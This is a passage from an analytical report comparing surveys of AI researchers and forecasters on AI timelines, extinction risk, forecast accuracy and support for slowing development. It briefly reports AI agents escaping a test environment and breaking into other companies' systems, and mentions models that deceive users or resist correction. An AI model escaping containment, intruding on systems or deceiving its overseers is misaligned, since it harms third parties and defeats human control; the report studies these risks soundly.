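In the 2016 ESPAI round, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI decades before those who had studied in North America. Researchers who had studied in Asia also expected it sooner in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia put HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. That figure compares Asia with all other regions combined, while the 2016 gap is with North America alone, so the two don't show whether the gap has shrunk.

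Researchers who had studied in Asia also gave a higher median risk of extinction or disempowerment, at 10% compared with 5% for both North America and Europe. On the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, however, their median for an extremely bad outcome was the same 5%, and for an extremely good one it was higher (15%, compared with 10%). These answers don't show clearly whether they were more or less afraid of AI overall.

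They were slightly less likely than average to respond, which makes the published HLMI date a little too late. They gave about 39% of the HLMI answers for which the region is known, and correcting for the lower response rate would raise this to about 46%. Because the groups' dates are 11 years apart, this correction would make the combined date less than a year earlier.

We can't infer from these results what researchers in China think. Asia includes India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries, and the survey groups people by where they took their first degree. Someone who took their first degree in Beijing and now works for a company in California counts as Asian, although they are on the American side of any race.

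In a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, about 61% said that AI will not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperate, while 26% thought it would be safe regardless. But they rated misaligned AI as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Among the problems AI might cause, surveillance worried them most. They may therefore support cooperation for reasons other than fear of extinction, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an agreement. However, students don't decide what Chinese companies build.

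Some of China's most prominent scientists talk about extinction. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the leadership of China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025, includes Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, and that all three have expressed concern about how deadly superhuman AI could be. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI campaigns on the dangers of superhuman AI and was looking for promising signs, so the examples don't show how common such views are.

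Field and colleagues interviewed a professor from China who gave a different picture. When the professor raised the intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people thought it impossible or years away. The professor also said that Chinese companies mostly wanted to use AI to make money. Both accounts could be true, since leading scientists can be much more worried than the engineers who build products.

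No survey on the scale of ESPAI appears to have asked researchers working in China how dangerous they think advanced AI is and whether they would support a joint slowdown. Claims that Chinese researchers don't care about the risks, or that they would welcome an agreement, are based on anecdotes. ESPAI could easily improve on this if it reported answers by the country where respondents work as well as the region where they studied.

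## How good have the forecasts been?

AI researchers have forecast many events, and some of the nearer ones can now be checked. Their forecasts from 2016 held up well for about six years. Since then, AI has advanced faster in mathematics and programming than almost anyone expected. It is too early to check the forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and nobody could check a forecast of extinction after it came true. The faster progress justifies moving the long-range dates earlier, perhaps by a decade, but it is a much weaker reason to change the estimates of risk.

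### The 2016 tasks

The 2016 round of ESPAI asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023) went through the list six and a half years later and judged that AI had done ten of them. By his estimate, the respondents had expected about nine.

He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability *pᵢ* that someone gave an event and the outcome *oᵢ*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

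B = [(*p₁* − *o₁*)² + … + (*pₙ* − *oₙ*)²] / *n*

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score worsened to about 0.27 when Levermore made all their predicted waiting times 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 when he made them 1.5 times shorter. As a group, they were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about the overall pace.

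They were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would manage. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' score. Levermore argues that the researchers knew something about the order, because their score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks. But he tried only one shuffle, and with his method the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. AI had done four of the eight tasks that the researchers thought at least 50% likely by then, and six of the other 24, so they had some idea of the order, but not much. Levermore rounded most probabilities down, which makes the researchers look slightly worse than they were. AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics.

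In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts and was impressed at first. He counted six tasks that AI did earlier than the median date and six that came later. He then graded the 2022 round, which repeated the questions, and those forecasts did very poorly. Nine tasks came earlier than the median date and none came later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

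AI had already done some of these tasks before the survey. An AI system beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win that tournament in 2027. Perhaps people assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about something that had already happened. That wouldn't explain the forecasts for five other tasks, which respondents had put between four and ten years away and ChatGPT managed three months after the survey closed.

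Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever year it is. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between not moving at all and moving the full six years. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because the medium-hard tasks happened to be about as far away as people habitually say. The HLMI date doesn't fit this pattern, because it stayed at 2060 or 2061 over the same period.

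### Payment sites, language models and mathematics

The 2023 round added some harder tasks. Several have an outcome by now, although in some cases the verdict is a matter of judgement:

| Task | Asked in | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | feasible by late 2026 |
| Fine-tune an open language model, given one sentence of instructions | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | feasible by late 2026 |
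| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2023 | 2050 | apparently September 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2051 | feasible by late 2026 |
| Beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | not by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | 2016 | late 2021 | not by early 2023 |

ESPAI calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a system to do it within a year, and both software tasks now easily meet that standard. Fine-tuning means giving an existing model extra training to improve it. METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on a harder task of the same kind, training a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Both forecasts were good, since an event with a 50% chance of happening by 2028 can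 easily happen in 2026.

The mathematical forecast of 2050 looks far too late. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. A strict grader might want to know how much human help the AI had, because the survey's task allows none once the system has its list of problems, but these results still came more than 20 years before the forecast date. The Putnam competition is for students and its problems have known answers, so a system that can solve open research problems should have no trouble with it.

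Researchers were not correcting this error as the date approached. Todd quotes the December 2024 round of ESPAI, in which more than 1,000 respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for the same kind of achievement. Researchers had forecast that it was 27 years away in 2023 and about 30 years away a year later, which is consistent with Platt's Law. AI apparently managed it less than two years after the 2024 survey.

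### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. He thought AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and that the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

Todd's own forecasts for two benchmarks were too low. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These predictions were higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He had also given AI only a 7% chance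 of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

Todd blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he put many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early scores. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 4% in the first half-year and from 32% to 64% in the fifth. Someone who sees the first gain of two percentage points and expects another two every six months will be badly wrong within a couple of years, even though the doubling rate hasn't changed.

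Forecasters did better on GDP and employment. Most expected no large effects by now, and Todd says there have been none. Superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

This record is useful but limited. Todd is grading himself as well as everyone else, and only five of his own forecasts were formal. Three of the outcomes fell within his range and two were far above it. The groups' errors also aren't independent, because one burst of progress explains most of them. If AI had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters might have been the most accurate.

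Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. This is generous to them, because a year's delay seems short but means that some things took three times as long as they said. If a chief executive who says AGI is five years away is wrong by the same ratio, it will take 15 years.

A second scorecard, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, shows more mixed results. It grades *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly more capable within a few years. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but the company's valuation reached $500 billion months later than in the scenario, and AI sped up AI research less than predicted. Todd puts the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, which is still very fast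 compared with what most researchers were forecasting.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR summarises a model's ability in a single number, its time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In its standard form, the curve for a task of length *t* is

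*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ]

where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and β measures how steeply its success falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which *p* is 0.8. If β is 1, this is a quarter of *h*, so a model that completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time would complete twelve-hour tasks half the time.

When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that this was more than four fifths of the increase the experts had expected for the whole year, with over seven months left.

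Newer models have very probably passed 3.4 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it generally did better than an early version of the preview. The tasks were no longer hard enough to show the model's limit. METR judged Mythos 5 roughly on trend, which suggests that the forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress, rather than that progress had suddenly jumped. Mythos 5.2, which METR assessed in the autumn, was substantially better than another recent Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

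The panel's next forecast also looks too late. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of managing eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters, who had previously underestimated AI the most, said 2028, and the public said 2037. Todd expects AI to reach six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. At that pace, the length of task AI can manage doubles about every eight months and would reach eight hours in the spring of 2027.

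The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling in task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons less impressive, but not the recent growth, which is all above 30 minutes.

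### Asking the same people again

Most surveys sample new people each time, so they can't show how an individual's forecast changes. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. They did this in 2019, got 84 responses, and could match 49 to the same person's 2016 answers.

Among participants who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. A change of wording can't explain this shift, because they saw the same definition of human-level AI both times. Only the new participants in 2019 saw a looser one.

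Some movement is reasonable, because every year without HLMI rules out the earliest dates. Suppose the group had given HLMI a 4% chance of arriving by 2019. When it didn't arrive, their 50% date should have moved to the year in which their original forecast reached 52%, about two years later, but it moved by 14 years. Zhang and colleagues found that the shift was not statistically significant, so with only 49 people it could be due to chance.

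Meanwhile, forecasts for several specific tasks had moved earlier. The 50% date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034 between the two surveys. Researchers evidently didn't treat progress on language as a reason to expect HLMI sooner. Either they thought the hard part of HLMI was something other than language, or they had never connected the two questions. If they hadn't connected them, their long-range dates may still not reflect what has happened since.

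### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious attempt to link accuracy on short-range questions to forecasts of long-range risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and debated about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in four stages. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

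The debate did not produce agreement about AI. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', but humanity's survival until 2100 would be almost no evidence for either side. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts gave it 97%, a ratio of 1.03.

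Shorter-range questions can tell the groups apart much sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks and competitions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
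| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic about AI, and the superforecasters were much worse. For each result, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly it favours the experts. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios:

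2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The results aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them. Treating them as independent gives odds of 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If they amount to a single surprise, the odds are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

Results from other fields weaken the case further. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. So experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were right only about AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

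Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. This somewhat supports Todd's view that he should have trusted the faster trend.

The Institute also found that the more accurate participants did not give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the others. The correlations between short-range accuracy and the long-range risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

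This means nobody can use the tournament to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%. It doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for judging extinction risk, because the participants differed little in accuracy and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. A better test will come in 2030, when more questions resolve, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

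The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The Institute asked them to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates most. This is more promising than scoring benchmark forecasts, because the participants say in advance what would count as evidence about the danger.

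### How far to move the dates

Suppose AI is advancing *k* times as fast as ESPAI respondents assumed in 2023. They put HLMI 24 years away, so the corrected 50% date would be

2023 + 24 / *k*

If *k* is 1.5, the forecast date for HLMI is 2039, and if *k* is 2, it is 2035. The date depends heavily on which forecasting errors we use to estimate *k*. If AI has solved a famous mathematical problem, it needed three years instead of the forecast 27, so *k* is 9. Applied to HLMI, that would give a date in 2025, which is plainly wrong, so progress in mathematics must have been unusually quick.

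A computer can check many mathematical and programming answers automatically, which makes it easier to train a model on them and to measure its progress. The HLMI date, by contrast, depends on the slowest tasks. In 2023, researchers put only six of 39 tasks more than ten years away, including solving a famous open problem and wiring a new house. The 2016 forecasts for robots were, if anything, too early.

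Office work is also harder for AI models to finish than benchmark scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

A *k* between 1.5 and 2 therefore seems reasonable, though this is a judgement, and it brings the 2047 date forward by eight to twelve years. This range would be too low if AI began to do most AI research itself, because progress could then speed up in robotics and everything else. METR thinks Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to fully automate this research, but isn't certain. LEAP's median AGI date of 2050 shouldn't get the same correction, because its experts answered in spring 2026, when they had already seen much of the recent progress.

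### Why the risk figures should move less

For extinction caused by human-level AI this century, the risk has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(HLMI by 2100) × P(extinction, given HLMI)

Faster progress mainly raises the chance that AGI arrives, which most forecasters already consider high. LEAP's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100. If someone with that view and a 5% risk estimate became certain that AGI was coming, their estimate would rise only to 6.25%. Answers to ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes shouldn't change for this reason, since that question already assumes HLMI. People who had thought human-level AI unlikely this century should change their estimates most. Someone who raises their estimate of its chance from 10% to 80%, and changes nothing else, should multiply their risk estimate by eight.

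The second part depends on whether people can control very capable systems and what they use them for. Earlier arrival could make this worse by leaving less time for safety research and regulation. It could also help a little if the same systems are good at safety research. A high score on FrontierMath doesn't show which effect is larger. Evidence about whether advanced models deceive their users or resist correction would be a much better reason to revise the 5%.

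## What do experts say when asked about the pace of development itself?

In October 2023, about 35% of the AI researchers who answered the question in ESPAI wanted AI to advance more slowly, 38% wanted it to advance faster and 27% preferred the speed at the time. Three years later, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Some researchers have probably changed their minds, but the two surveys used different questions. AI also sped up in between, so a researcher who still wants the pace of 2023 would now have to favour a slowdown.

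### If every project changed speed together

ESPAI asked what speed of worldwide progress over five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future". The 675 answers came out like this:

| Preferred speed | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 32 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 202 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 182 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 154 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 105 |

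Only 25 more people wanted faster progress than slower progress, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Grace and colleagues note that large changes of speed were less popular than small ones. This difference was much greater for slowing down, since three people wanted much faster progress for every one who wanted it much slower. Still, a third of these researchers would feel better about the future if AI progress were slower, even though their careers depend on it.

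Respondents were asked to assume that any change "affects all projects equally", which removes the most common reason for refusing to slow down, that a rival would get ahead. Their answers therefore measure support for a joint slowdown, not a unilateral one.

The distinction matters because governments tend to object to the assumption, not the preference. In September 2026, according to Axios, the US Treasury objected, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Someone who fully agreed with that could still have chosen "much slower" in ESPAI.

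The instruction also rules out some cautious opinions. A researcher who thinks one company is reckless may want that company to slow down while the careful ones carry on, but she can't say so in her answer. Respondents can also favour a slowdown without having to accept treaty negotiations, inspectors in data centres or the risk of cheating. Some of the 35% would presumably lose interest if they had to accept all that.

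In the same survey, 70% of researchers said society should give AI safety research a higher priority, but only 35% preferred slower progress. So at least half of those who wanted safety research to have a higher priority were content with the current pace or wanted a faster one. They may have hoped that safety research could catch up without a slowdown, or thought that the benefits of AI were worth hurrying for.

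### How soon to build AGI

Severin Field's survey, published in January 2025, asked when "we should build AGI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. There were four options:

- "We should develop more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible"
- "Soon, but not as fast as possible"
- "Eventually, but not soon"
- "We should never build AGI"

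| Profession | As fast as possible | Soon | Eventually | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics (57) | 23% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Industry (14) | 36% | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| Safety researchers (8) | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Other (7) | 29% | 29% | 43% | 0% |
| Everyone (86) | 23% | 28% | 42% | 7% |

(The group sizes in Field's own chart are larger, with ten safety researchers, for example. But 25% of ten people is two and a half. The percentages fit the smaller numbers here, which suggests that about a quarter of the 111 respondents didn't answer this question.)

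People in industry seem to favor speed more than academics do, but there were only 14 people in the industry group. If two of the five who chose "as fast as possible" had answered differently, the gap would have disappeared. The safety researchers' preference for waiting is clearer, though it comes from only eight people.

The overall result can support opposite headlines. A majority (51%) wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible, but a larger majority (77%) did not want it as fast as possible. The 28% who chose "soon, but not as fast as possible" are in both groups.

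"Eventually, but not soon" is also ambiguous, because it can be a wish or a forecast. Forty-two percent of Field's respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Someone who thinks AGI is 60 years away may choose "eventually" because "soon" seems impossible, without wanting anyone to slow down.

Some of the answers clearly reflect views about danger. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 when asked whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who never wanted AGI averaged 1.8, although there were only about six of them. This fits Field's division between people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent.

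The question doesn't define "we", which could mean humanity, the United States or the respondent's employer. So the answers don't distinguish a joint slowdown from a unilateral one either, and unlike ESPAI, the question doesn't specify which one respondents should assume.

Two larger surveys asked in passing about the speed of AI development. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it. This appears to be the University College London survey from the summer of 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues sent it to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and offered no payment. The response rate was 7.6%, about half of ESPAI's.

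O'Donovan and colleagues also quote the AAAI's survey, in which 77% of respondents gave priority to designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. This is weak evidence about how fast they think development should go, because few people would turn down an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and someone could want both goals.

The fastest option was unpopular in all four surveys, with support from 16% of respondents in ESPAI, 23% in Field's survey, 23% in the AAAI's and 29% in the one that Tech Brew covered. Surveys from 2023 to early 2025 therefore give little support to company leaders who develop AI as fast as they can and say that the field is behind them. But no survey from those years shows a clear majority for slowing down either.

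### The risk that security professionals would accept

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The survey targeted people with significant experience in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence, military planning, diplomacy, and nuclear and biological weapons. Most (87%) worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had spent ten years there. More than 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, so the respondents were unusually interested in AI and don't represent American officials as a whole.

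To learn how respondents weighed the risk of losing control of very advanced AI against its benefits, the institute compared each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe with the highest risk that person would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. The project takes the name "Compton constant" from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead.

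This is a more useful question for policy than a bare probability, because a 5% risk means something different to a person who would accept 10% and a person who would accept 0.1%. But the 61% is easy to misread. Call a person's estimate *r* and the highest acceptable risk *a*. The person belongs to the 61% if

*r* ≥ *a*

Three imaginary respondents show what this does:

| Estimated risk (*r*) | Acceptable risk (*a*) | Part of the 61%? |
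|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | yes |
| 5% | 5% | yes |
| 20% | 25% | no |

The 61% includes the least frightened of the three people but not the most frightened. Anyone who gives 0% as the acceptable risk is counted automatically, however low they think the actual risk is. The person in the middle row, who thinks the risk is exactly at the limit of what is acceptable, is counted too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most respondents believe the risk already *exceeds* their limit, but the 61% includes ties, which are common when people answer in round numbers.

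About one in four respondents put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. If the comparison used those estimates, most of the 61% must have put the risk below 10% and still found it too high, or only just acceptable. The result therefore reflects their low tolerance for risk as much as their estimates of it.

The respondents thought a loss of control was far more likely than a catastrophe. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% gave at least a 10% chance. Only a quarter gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, so most evidently think people could lose control of an AI system without a global disaster following.

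The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in the project, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. Probably no one tampered with the answers. A sponsor's interests are more likely to influence the choice of questions, and asking people how much risk of catastrophe they would accept invites them to think of AI development as a gamble. A sponsor worried about China might have asked how much risk of Chinese dominance they would accept.

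These respondents were already concerned about rivals, though. 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from advanced AI, compared with 39% for humans gradually handing over decisions to AI. A majority (54%) expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely. Even so, according to the survey's foreword, they lean towards caution when balancing speed against safety, and they would not prioritize general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. This is good evidence that people can take the rivalry with China seriously and still dislike the current pace.

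It doesn't follow that 61% would support an American slowdown. Someone who thinks the risk is too high may also think it would be just as high if China built the same systems a year later. Comparing *r* and *a* leaves out how much of the risk the United States could remove by acting alone.

In a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 foreign policy experts, only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI. Anyone who doubts that they will has a reason to want slower development, even if the technology is no more dangerous than its makers say.

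### What 1,171 signatures show

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki and John Schulman, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

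The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. ESPAI had already asked researchers in 2023 about a similar argument, that a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct.

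The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing this kind of work, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. An employee who is happy with the current speed but wants the ability to slow down if needed could sign it. Adding the signatories to the 35% of ESPAI respondents who wanted slower progress would therefore be wrong.

A count of signatures also has no denominator. Survey organisers know how many people they asked and how many said no, but nobody records who read a petition and decided against signing it. An employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, thought the text was too weak, feared for their job or been on holiday.

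If the companies employ 20,000 people who could have signed, the signatories would be about 6% of them. Real support could be anywhere from 6% to nearly 100%, because we don't know what the others think. Knowing the exact number of employees would not narrow this range by much.

ESPAI shows that a long list of signatures proves little about the balance of opinion. If all 18,459 researchers who received an invitation to the survey had held the same views as those who answered, about 6,400 would have preferred slower progress and about 7,100 would have preferred faster progress. A campaigner with a good mailing list could have collected thousands of signatures for either side.

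Still, unlike a confidential survey, the statement proves that concern about speed isn't confined to outsiders or people who don't understand the technology. It also leaves no doubt about which question the signatories thought they were answering, because they agreed to a particular text. That text says each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down, which is the problem that ESPAI told people to ignore.

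Signing in public is also a stronger commitment than answering a survey, because colleagues, employers and journalists can see it. But signing takes less courage when the chief executive is saying much the same thing. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this rattled even the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who paused some of its training and later said that "we may have to pace" development. Employees of the leading companies might also benefit from a joint slowdown that left their employers in the lead.

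Schulman said he signed for a different reason, to help establish "common knowledge" that the companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose that most of the staff at two rival companies would like both to slow down, but each group thinks the other would laugh at the idea. They could learn the percentages from an anonymous survey, but with a public list they know who agrees and can start talking to each other.

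### Did researchers change their minds?

According to Sandle, more than half of the researchers in a survey reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The survey's wording and sample are unknown, so it is impossible to say how this result relates to the 35% in ESPAI. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two very different policies. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

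Put in order, the surveys of researchers seem to show caution growing steadily. A different way of counting the same answers gives a different impression:

| Survey | Answers that sound cautious | Did not choose the fastest option |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 35% (slower) | 84% |
| The survey in Tech Brew, probably mid-2024 | about 40% (against "as quickly as possible") | 71% |
| Field, published January 2025 | 49% (eventually or never) | 77% |
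| The survey in Sandle, reported November 2026 | more than 50% (slow or stop) | unknown |

The table doesn't show a real trend, because each row comes from a different question. The middle column rises from 35% to more than 50%, while the right-hand column, if anything, falls. Chance alone wouldn't explain the rise, since ESPAI's figure has a margin of error of only about four points, but different wording or a sample with more safety researchers easily could.

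AI's own acceleration could also explain it. ESPAI's middle option was the "current speed", which meant the speed of October 2023. Benjamin Todd and others think that progress has become faster since then. Suppose they are right, and every researcher still wants the same speed as in 2023. The 35% who wanted slower progress would still want it, and the 27% who chose the current speed would now want slower progress too. That makes 62%, without anyone changing their mind about the ideal speed. The total would be higher if progress is now also too fast for some of those who asked for "somewhat faster".

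This is probably too simple, because people get used to things, and some of those who chose the current speed may just have meant that nobody should interfere. If only half of them still wanted the pace of 2023, the total would be 48%. But even 48% is most of the way from 35% to the figure in the news.

ESPAI has asked nearly the same question in three surveys, so it gives some idea of how researchers' views have changed. The share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Researchers did become more cautious in this sense, but mostly before ChatGPT came out. The rise from 2022 to 2023, when ChatGPT and the big open letters appeared, was only two points and could be chance. So dramatic events don't always change researchers' views as much as one might expect.

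The events of 2026 were more alarming than those of 2023 because AI agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems. Neither ESPAI nor the national security survey can show what effect this had. Respondents to the national security survey were already leaning towards caution when it closed, six days before OpenAI's disclosure.

Polls of the public can't stand in for surveys of researchers, who have been much more positive about AI. In October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In the University College London survey, only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public. Researchers' views may well have shifted in the same direction as the public's since then, but they were more positive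 to begin with.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese AI experts on the risks and the best ways to address them, but predicts "no clear majority" among them for now.

Opinion has probably moved somewhat towards caution, most visibly inside the AI companies, where more than a thousand people have now signed a request for ways to slow development. No good measure exists of how much the views of researchers in general have changed. A rise from 35% to more than half is about what one would expect if their views had hardly changed but AI development had sped up.

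## How should conflicting answers be combined and weighed?

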